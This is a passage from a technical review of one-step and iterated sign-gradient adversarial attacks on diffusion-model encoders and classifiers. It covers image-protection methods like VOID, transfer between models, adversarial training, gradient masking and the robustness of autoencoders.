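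These findings are compatible with a weak encoder. Pixel changes meant to disturb the denoiser must still pass through the encoder, which can amplify them. The loss on the denoiser may then help by selecting the latent changes that do the most harm. The experiments that start from the latent vector test the denoiser on its own, and it resisted well. An owner can therefore benefit from including the denoiser in the loss even if the encoder is more fragile.

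### A loss on the encoder's variance

Most encoder attacks try to move the mean μ of the latent distribution. VOID, a protection method that Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VOID*, introduced, instead increases its standard deviation σ. Its main loss is the sum of the encoder's standard deviations,

L_enc = σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₙ,

and the perturbation makes this sum as large as possible. The model then draws z = μ + σξ from a much wider distribution, and the random part overwhelms the content of the picture.

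In an untargeted latent attack, an increase in the variances was an unhelpful side effect of comparing two random draws. VOID uses it deliberately. The attack needs no target and no random start, because the gradient is

g = J_σᵀ(1, 1, …, 1),

which is generally not zero at the original image. The sign step that raises this loss is δ = +ε sign(g).

Qiu and colleagues chose σ after estimating how strongly the encoder's two outputs, the mean and the standard deviation, respond to changes in the input. Across five encoders, the largest response averaged 0.78 for the mean and 6.46 for the standard deviation. They say the encoder damps perturbations as it computes the mean. This seems to contradict Xue and colleagues' finding that latent changes can be ten times as large as pixel changes.

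Both can be true if the two papers measure size differently. Suppose a latent mean depends on 100 pixels, each with weight 0.078. The mean changes by at most 0.78 times the perturbation's Euclidean norm. But a sign step that moves every pixel by ε changes the mean by 100 × 0.078 × ε, or 7.8ε. A map that shrinks Euclidean distances can therefore amplify a perturbation limited by the maximum norm, which is the norm Xue and colleagues used.

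VOID's second loss concerns the denoiser. At each denoising step, the model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and uses the difference to steer the picture towards the prompt. Let L_guide be the standard deviation of the values in that difference. VOID maximises

10 L_enc − L_guide,

which widens the latent distribution and weakens the steering. The update is again an iterated sign step:

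δ ← clip(δ + η sign(∇L)),

where L is the combined loss, η is the step size and clip keeps every change within ε = 8/255. A mask then sets δ to zero in half of the picture, leaving changes only in textured areas where people are less likely to notice them. As with clipping, the sign step remains the best step for the linearised loss, but the predicted improvement loses the masked pixels' share of ‖g‖₁.

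Qiu and colleagues compared VOID with 24 earlier methods on five collections of images. Averaged over six ways of imitating or editing pictures, VOID's FID was 365, against 113 for the best earlier method and 14 for random noise. PhotoGuard scored only 28 at the same budget of 8/255, half the budget that Salman and colleagues had used. (FID values from different papers are not comparable, since they depend on the images and on what the researchers compare.)

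An ablation supports the idea that the encoder is the weak part. The encoder loss alone gave an average FID of 366. Adding the guidance loss lowered the average to 350 but improved the results on two other models. The mask lowered the FID further and made the perturbation less visible.

In the same tests, the earlier methods fell far short of replacing the picture's content. The latent vectors of the pictures they protected stayed much closer to those of the originals than to the intended targets. Their similarity to the original vectors averaged about 0.65, where 1 means the same direction, and VOID reduced it to about zero. Tabacof and colleagues had found a similar limit in attacks on autoencoders.

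Qiu and colleagues give another reason why targeted protections fade. Before denoising, the model multiplies the latent vector by a factor that falls as it adds more noise. At a setting for strong edits, the factor is about 0.2, so only a fifth of the protective change remains. The same factor also shrinks the original picture's latent content, so strong edits keep less of what the owner wants to protect. At the strongest setting they tested, the FID of two leading earlier methods fell to 7 and 10, while VOID's was 306. The variance that VOID adds is apparently large enough to survive the shrinking.

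### Would one step be enough?

Published results give little direct evidence of how well FGSM works against current image-generation systems. In their main experiments, Salman and colleagues compare the 200-step encoder attack with the diffusion attack and random noise, but not with FGSM. Xue and colleagues describe attacks with more than 100 iterations. *DCT-Shield* (2025) names both PGD and FGSM as algorithms for protecting images under a maximum-norm budget, which shows that FGSM is a recognised option but not that it is effective.

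Qiu and colleagues measured the effect of the number of iterations and stopped at about 1,000, after which VOID's effectiveness levelled off. This supports using many small steps, but it does not show how one large step would perform, because a run that stops early may not have used its whole budget, whereas FGSM uses all of it in one step. A fair test would set η equal to ε, stop after one step and compare the result with the full run.

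The result of such a test might depend on the loss. The gradient of L_enc involves no random draw, so its signs are exact at the original image, and the only uncertainty is how quickly they flip as the pixel values change. A loss on the denoiser depends on random noise and a randomly chosen denoising step, so FGSM would need to average the gradient over many draws, as it does for an output attack on a VAE.

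VOID took 3.79 minutes per image on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, or about 0.23 seconds for each of its 1,000 iterations. A one-step version could therefore protect roughly 1,000 images in the time VOID now needs for one. It would save less than four minutes on a single image, so the speedup would matter mainly for collections.

Other methods can also save that time. *One Noise to Fool Them All* uses an iterative attack to find a single perturbation that disrupts the encoder on many pictures, including ones not used to compute it. The owner can then add the same perturbation to a new picture without computing a gradient. Yang and colleagues also mention IDProtector, which trains a separate network to produce a perturbation in one pass. Both methods are fast for each new picture, but finding the perturbation or training the network beforehand still takes many steps.

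### Transfer between models

The owner of a published picture rarely knows which model someone will use on it. *MIRAGE* points out that most of the powerful image editors are available only through an interface that hides their weights. The owner therefore has to compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the hidden one.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer between classifiers with different architectures or training data, and saw this as further support for their linear explanation of such examples. If networks behave almost linearly and learn similar weights, a step that fools one should also fool another.

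The signs of the gradients make this more precise. Let g be the gradient on the model that the owner has and h the gradient on the other model. The step −ε sign(g) lowers the linearised loss of the second model by

ε(h₁ sign(g₁) + … + hₙ sign(gₙ)) = ε‖h‖₁(2q − 1).

Here q is the share of ‖h‖₁ that comes from pixels where the two gradients have the same sign, assuming no entry of g is zero. If q = 1, the step decreases the loss as much as one computed on the second model. If q = 0.6, it achieves 20 per cent of that decrease, and if q is below 0.5, it increases the loss.

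Even weak agreement can be far better than random signs. In a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which has 786,432 colour values, suppose the entries of h have similar magnitudes. Random signs then typically produce a change, up or down, of only about 0.1 per cent of the possible decrease, whereas q = 0.51 gives a decrease of 2 per cent of it. In a latent attack, the two encoders can use different latent codes, because the change to the picture only has to move each encoder's output towards that encoder's own latent vector for the target.

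Goodfellow and colleagues measured how well adversarial images transfer between an ordinary maxout network and a version trained to resist FGSM. The ordinary network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the images altered to fool it, while the resistant network misclassified only 19.6 per cent of the same images. When images were altered to fool the resistant network, the ordinary one misclassified 40.9 per cent of them. These figures probably understate transfer between two ordinary networks, since one of the pair was trained to withstand this attack.

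In recent tests on classifiers, the attack's success rate varied widely with the architecture. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, tested GI-FGSM, an iterated sign attack designed to transfer well. Perturbations computed on the convolutional network ResNet-50 fooled that network every time, the deeper ResNet-152 65.0 per cent of the time, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 only 15.7 per cent of the time.

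Shaar and colleagues did better by attacking classifiers through Stable Diffusion's VAE. They altered the latent vector, decoded it, and used the resulting image as the adversarial example. This succeeded 71.3 per cent of the time on ViT-B/16. They attribute the improvement to the decoder, which turns latent changes into smooth patterns instead of the fine noise typical of pixel attacks. Their method used Adam and a penalty for exceeding the pixel budget, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sign step.

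Qiu and colleagues computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and tested them on five other models. The table lists the FID for VOID and for Smooth, an earlier method that attacks the denoiser.

| Model used for editing | Smooth | VOID |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 (source) | 121 | 299 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 108 | 301 |
| DreamShaper | 64 | 310 |
| Latent Consistency Model | 87 | 304 |
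| FLUX.1 Kontext | 28 | 105 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 20 | 87 |

VOID was no less effective on the first three of the other models. However, these models are closely related to the source model, and the differences that Qiu and colleagues list are in the text encoders, later fine-tuning and distillation, not in the image encoder. Success on these models is therefore weak evidence that a perturbation transfers to an unfamiliar image encoder.

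The two FLUX models, which use transformers for denoising, are a harder test. VOID's scores fell to about a third of their value on the source model, though they remained well above the scores of 8 and 11 for random noise. The edited pictures had strong colour shifts and distortions instead of turning into noise. The first four rows use one editing method, SDEdit, so the FLUX scores may not be strictly comparable with them.

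An owner can improve transfer by computing the perturbation on several models at once. When Qiu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and v2.1 together, VOID's average FID for SDEdit on DreamShaper and the Latent Consistency Model was 363, compared with 307 and 300 for either version alone. These results all come from the iterated attack. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests on classifiers, one-step perturbations transferred better than iterated ones, so FGSM might lose less of its effect than PGD when the encoder changes, but that remains to be measured.

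A picture's protection also has to work against future models. Salman and colleagues do not expect any perturbation to transfer perfectly. They propose that a developer offer a service that protects pictures against its current model, then train later models to respond to the same perturbations. This would remove the need for transfer between that developer's models, but it depends on the developer's cooperation.

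Changes to the picture after publication can also weaken the protection. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) found that ordinary re-encoding reduced the effect of PhotoGuard's encoder attack, and Yang and colleagues found that purification, which uses a generative model to clean a picture, weakened several later methods. VOID held up better, but seven of the eight countermeasures that Qiu and colleagues tried lowered its FID for SDEdit from 299 to between 113 and 205.

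## Defences and what they do to a one-step attack

A sign step changes the loss by about ε‖g‖₁, with an error due to the curvature of the loss. A defence can weaken the step by shrinking the gradient g, making the loss so curved that this estimate is inaccurate, or adding noise that gives the attacker some wrong signs. Only a smaller gradient also limits every other attack with the same budget.

### Why a smaller gradient is different

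Let G be the largest value that ‖∇ℓ‖₁ takes anywhere within the budget. For every permitted perturbation, however the attacker found it,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ εG.

The gradient has to be small throughout the permitted region, not just at the original image. It also has to be small relative to the decrease in loss the attacker needs, because dividing the loss by 1,000 divides G by 1,000 without changing the model's outputs.

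Curvature gives no such limit. Suppose an attack can change one pixel by up to 0.1, and the loss starts at 1 and falls at a rate of 5 as the pixel gets brighter. FGSM brightens the pixel by 0.1, and the loss falls to 0.5. If a defence reverses the slope within 0.01 of the pixel's original value and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, FGSM darkens the pixel by 0.1 instead, and the loss rises to 1.4. Brightening it by 0.1 would still lower the loss to 0.6. The defence makes FGSM step in the wrong direction, but it leaves the slope's magnitude at 5 everywhere and does not remove the perturbation that works.

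Noise has a similar weakness, because an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the term gradient masking for defences that prevent an attacker from getting meaningful gradients from a model. It distinguishes stochastic gradients, which random operations obscure, from shattered gradients, which are hard to compute because the model contains a non-differentiable operation such as rounding. Several defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 relied on gradient masking, and other researchers bypassed them shortly after the acceptance decisions.

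### Training on FGSM examples

Adversarial training shows the network attacked images during training and teaches it to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised

a J(θ, x, y) + (1 − a) J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y),

with a = 0.5 in all their experiments. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is the loss on the FGSM version of the same image. The training program recomputes that version as the weights change.

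For logistic regression, the second term is the ordinary loss with the margin reduced by ε‖w‖₁, so training favours weights with a smaller ‖w‖₁ and therefore a smaller gradient. Weight decay on ‖w‖₁ also shrinks the gradient, but it keeps penalising the weights even when the model already has a comfortable margin. On a maxout network for handwritten digits, a decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer left a training error of over 5 per cent, while adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25.

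Adversarial training cut the network's error on FGSM images from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained with random noise as a control, the error on FGSM images was 86.2 per cent with ε added or subtracted at random and 90.4 per cent with uniform noise, so the benefit depended on the direction of the perturbation. Adversarial training also lowered the error on unaltered digits from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4 per cent.

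The fall to 17.9 per cent is ambiguous because the test used the same attack as the training. Either a smaller gradient or a more curved loss would produce such a result.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues applied adversarial training to Inception v3 on ImageNet. They replaced half of each batch of 32 pictures with attacked versions. They drew a new budget ε of up to 16 for each attacked picture, because a network trained with a fixed ε resisted only attacks with that ε. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the trained networks labelled correctly.

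| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| One step towards the least likely label | Same as in training | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| One step towards the least likely label | Iterated, towards the least likely label | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
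| One step towards the least likely label | Iterated, away from the true label | 77.4 | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM images was more accurate on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones, an effect they call label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute a simple, predictable pattern, and they believe the network learns to recognise the label from that pattern. The effect disappeared when they used an attack without access to the true label, or an iterated attack, whose patterns are more varied. They therefore advise against testing a network with FGSM on the true label, and suggest using the network's most likely predicted label instead.

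They also re-examined the digit classifier from 2014 and found that it leaked 79 labels out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed the leak because the attack caused far more errors than that.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes this explanation because it observed label leaking even when the attack did not use true labels. It suggests that, over a range of small budgets, the step meant to raise the loss lowers it, as happens with the reversed slope in the one-pixel example. The disagreement matters for targeted attacks because they pass a target to the loss instead of the true label. If leaking requires the true label, it cannot affect these attacks, but a reversed slope could still make their step move the loss in the wrong direction.

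More seriously, training on one-step attacks gave almost no protection against iterated ones, as the last two rows of the table show. At ε = 16, a network trained this way was 1.5 per cent accurate under the iterated attack towards the least likely label, compared with 0.7 per cent for a normally trained network.

### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* why the network could resist a one-step attack but fail against an attack with several steps. One-step training can reach a low loss either by making the network resistant to every perturbation within the budget or by making its loss so curved near each image that a linear approximation produces weak attacks.

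The table compares the adversarially trained Inception v3 with a normally trained one. All the attacks aim at the least likely label, with a budget of 16/256 of the pixel range. The error rates count any wrong label, not only the target.

| Measurement | Normal training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss reached by one step, as a share of that reached by an iterated attack | 19% | 7% |
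| Cosine similarity of one-step and iterated perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average gradient norm | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Error after one step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error after a random start and one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Error after two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The paper says one step gets "within 19%" of the best loss, but it treats the fall to 7 per cent as worse, so the figures must be shares of the best loss. The gradient had grown, so a smaller gradient cannot explain the network's resistance. Plots of the loss showed sharp curvature close to the original images.

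The attacker can escape this curvature by moving a short distance at random before computing the gradient. For a targeted attack, the two moves are

x′ = x + a sign(noise),
attacked image = x′ − (ε − a) sign(∇ℓ(x′)),

with a = ε/2 in these tests. The attack still needs only one gradient and stays within the budget. In the one-pixel example, a random move of 0.05 towards brighter values takes the attacker past the reversed slope, and the sign step then reaches the loss of 0.6. A random move towards darker values leads back to the original pixel, so the attack works half the time.

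A random move followed by one gradient step fooled the adversarially trained network more often than two gradient steps did. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the network's local gradients were worse than random directions. On a second adversarially trained network, Inception ResNet v2, the random start raised the error from 21.4 to 37.5 per cent, but two gradient steps raised it slightly more, to 41.6 per cent.

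Transferred images gave further evidence of masking. Images altered to fool a normal Inception v3 fooled the adversarially trained version 35.6 per cent of the time, more often than images altered using the trained version's own gradients. The training had also weakened the attack itself, since images made with the adversarially trained network caused an error of 31.1 per cent on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2 per cent for images made with the normal network.

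Ensemble adversarial training uses other networks with fixed weights to compute some of the attacks on its training images, so the network being trained cannot weaken those attacks. For Inception v3, it lowered the highest error rate under any transferred attack from 40.8 to between 33 and 34 per cent. Iterated attacks that used the network's own weights still succeeded about as often as before.

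An alternative is to train on the attack with a random start, but results differ on whether this is enough. Tramèr and colleagues' digit classifier reached over 90 per cent accuracy against that attack but only 18.0 per cent against 20 steps of PGD. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that a random start prevented label leaking and gradient masking during training, although it weakened the one-step attack when used for testing.

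### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made one-step training work by changing the random start and the step size. They drew the starting perturbation uniformly from the whole budget, took a sign step of 1.25ε and clipped the result. They tested the method on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) with a budget of 8/255, using a strong PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 random starts.

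| Attack used in training | Step size | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step from a random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step from a random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step from a random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | not stated | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

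Wong and colleagues say their method is just as effective as PGD training. In their own table, PGD training scored 4.6 percentage points higher, though it took more than five times as long.

The failure in the first and fourth rows is called catastrophic overfitting. The network first becomes somewhat robust, then suddenly loses all its accuracy under PGD. Stopping before the collapse preserved some of the robustness. With FGSM from the original image, accuracy was then 38.86 per cent under PGD, but only 71.14 per cent on unaltered images.

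In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) followed a network through such a collapse. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 per cent to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. Gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass. A perfectly linear loss would score 1, so the loss had gone from nearly linear to having almost unrelated gradients at neighbouring points.

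In a network with one layer and four filters, the cause was a single filter that had learned to detect edges and so also amplified fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find a comparable cause in deep networks.

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps because training then covers the whole range of permitted perturbations, whereas FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD perturbations pushed to the full ε at every pixel. Accuracy under PGD attack was 50.64 per cent, compared with 50.48 per cent for ordinary PGD training, so training did not need to cover the whole range.

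Their own explanation is that a random start followed by clipping produces shorter perturbations, and the linearisation is more accurate over shorter distances. With a step of 1.25ε, the perturbation's typical Euclidean length is about 0.89 times that of a full sign step. For ε = 8/255, this equals the length of a plain sign step of about 7/255. With early stopping in both cases, training with that shorter step and no random start gave 45.35 per cent accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60 per cent with the random start.

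*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the benefit to recovery from collapse instead. In its experiments, a network trained on FGSM without a random start stayed robust if training switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robustness began to collapse. The two explanations are compatible, since shorter steps could make a collapse less likely and better attacks could repair one.

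A random start only postpones the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable training budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and that accuracy under PGD was zero at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) found that a small step of 4/255 avoided the collapse, while larger steps taken from the original image made it more likely.

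Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that penalises low gradient alignment. This keeps the linearisation accurate, so FGSM continues to supply strong training examples, and it prevented the collapse even at a budget of 32/255. Training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone, which cancels much of the time saved by taking one step.

In 2025, *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* measured a small gap between FGSM and PGD training on pretrained classifiers. That result does not remove the risk when a model is trained from scratch.

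### Limits on an encoder

Defences designed for generative models have received less attention, and Sun and colleagues described them as rare in 2021. The bound on the loss has a direct counterpart for an autoencoder. Let S be the encoder's sensitivity, the greatest Euclidean distance that the latent vector can move per unit of budget. Then

‖encoder(x + δ) − encoder(x)‖₂ ≤ Sε,

and no attack can reach z_t with a budget below ‖z − z_t‖₂/S.

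For the linear encoder with four pixels, S is √7.25, or about 2.69, and the target is 0.71 away. This gives a lower bound of about 0.26 on the attacker's budget. The smallest budget that works is 1/3, because the direction in which this encoder is most sensitive does not point at the target.

A useful defence has to limit how much a small change to the input can change the whole autoencoder's output. Lowering S alone does not ensure this. If a designer halves all the encoder's weights, S halves, but so does the distance between any two latent vectors, and the attacker still needs the same budget. Doubling the decoder's weights can then restore the original reconstructions.

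Let K be the largest ratio between the change in the reconstruction and the change in the input, both in Euclidean norm. Turning x̂ into x̂_t requires a perturbation of length at least ‖x̂ − x̂_t‖₂/K. An autoencoder that reproduces two pictures perfectly must have a K of at least 1, because replacing one picture with the other changes the input and output equally. At K = 1, the attacker has to change the input at least as much as the output changes. With any lower K, the reconstructions of two different pictures would differ less than the pictures themselves.

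The random noise ξ in a VAE offers little protection by itself, because an attacker can average it out or compute the gradient with ξ = 0. During training, however, the decoder has to produce a good reconstruction from every latent vector the noise is likely to generate, which tends to make it less sensitive to small latent changes.

More noise also makes the original and attacked distributions harder to tell apart. If the encoder uses the same fixed σ in every dimension, and S is the sensitivity of its mean, the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most

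S²ε²/(2σ²).

For the four-pixel encoder with ε = 0.1, this limit is 3.6 when σ = 0.1 but only 0.15 when σ = 0.5. A stronger penalty on the encoder's distribution pushes σ towards 1 and the means towards zero, which lowers the limit. The penalty also leaves less information about the picture in the latent vector, so reconstructions get worse.

*Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) reported that stronger penalties designed to separate the latent factors made VAEs harder to attack but reduced the quality of their reconstructions. To recover the quality, the paper applied these penalties to VAEs with several layers of latent variables. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) instead limited the sensitivity of the encoder and decoder during training, to guarantee a minimum size for any perturbation that changes the reconstruction by more than a set amount.

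*Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022) leaves the training unchanged. After encoding a picture, it uses random sampling to move the latent vector towards the distribution that the decoder implies for that picture. A small perturbation may shift the encoder's output a long way while hardly changing this distribution, so the correction can undo much of the attack. In a fair test, the attacker should know about the correction, because random sampling can also hide gradients.

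In the earlier scenario, the sender transmits a latent vector, and an attacker who could alter that vector would bypass all limits on the encoder. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, attacked the latent vectors of three kinds of VAE, and the reconstructions got worse as the budget grew. Autoencoders without random sampling resisted better, which suggests that the noise used in training does not guarantee a less sensitive decoder. Lu and Chen also found signs that separating the latent factors made models more vulnerable to latent changes, although the 2019 paper found that it helped against altered pictures. Both could be true if the penalty packs the latent vectors of different pictures closer together.

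Lu and Chen's printed formula for their untargeted attack starts at the original latent vector, where the gradient is zero. Their reconstructions did change, so their program probably used a different starting point or loss.

For the VAEs inside diffusion models, limiting only the mean would not stop an attack such as VOID, which increases the standard deviation instead. The bound above assumes a fixed σ, so a defence for these encoders would have to limit both the mean and the standard deviation.

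### Testing a defence

Resistance to FGSM alone is not evidence of robustness. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network collapsed, its score in an FGSM test doubled, but PGD could now fool it on every image.

*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) applies five checks for gradient masking, taken from earlier work by Athalye and colleagues. A tester should be suspicious if:

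- one-step attacks do better than iterated ones;
- images made on another model do better than attacks that use the model's own weights;
- attacks without a meaningful budget fail to reach 100 per cent success;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger budget does not increase the success rate.

The paper's own defence passed all five tests and showed no signs of masking, but a one-step test would still have overstated its accuracy under attack by 32 percentage points. Its accuracy was 76.81 per cent against one step of PGD and 44.83 per cent against 40 steps. It was 70.13 per cent accurate on attack images made on another model. As the budget rose from 8/255 to 64/255, accuracy under 40 steps fell steadily to 8.12 per cent.

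The first check can also expose a badly designed test, such as Neogi's comparison on LiDAR scans, where the PGD steps were too small. But a network can pass this check and still mask its gradients from FGSM, as the collapsed network did. The tester has to run a strong iterated attack and look at the result itself.

For an autoencoder, a failed FGSM attack is even weaker evidence of robustness, since Kos and colleagues found FGSM ineffective against autoencoders that had no defence. A convincing test would use PGD with several random starts and enough total movement to cover the budget, and would average the gradients over draws of ξ. It would also include both the latent and the output loss, because DRAW resisted latent-loss attacks much better than output-loss attacks. If FGSM succeeds, no further testing is needed, because one successful perturbation within the budget proves that the model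 is vulnerable.
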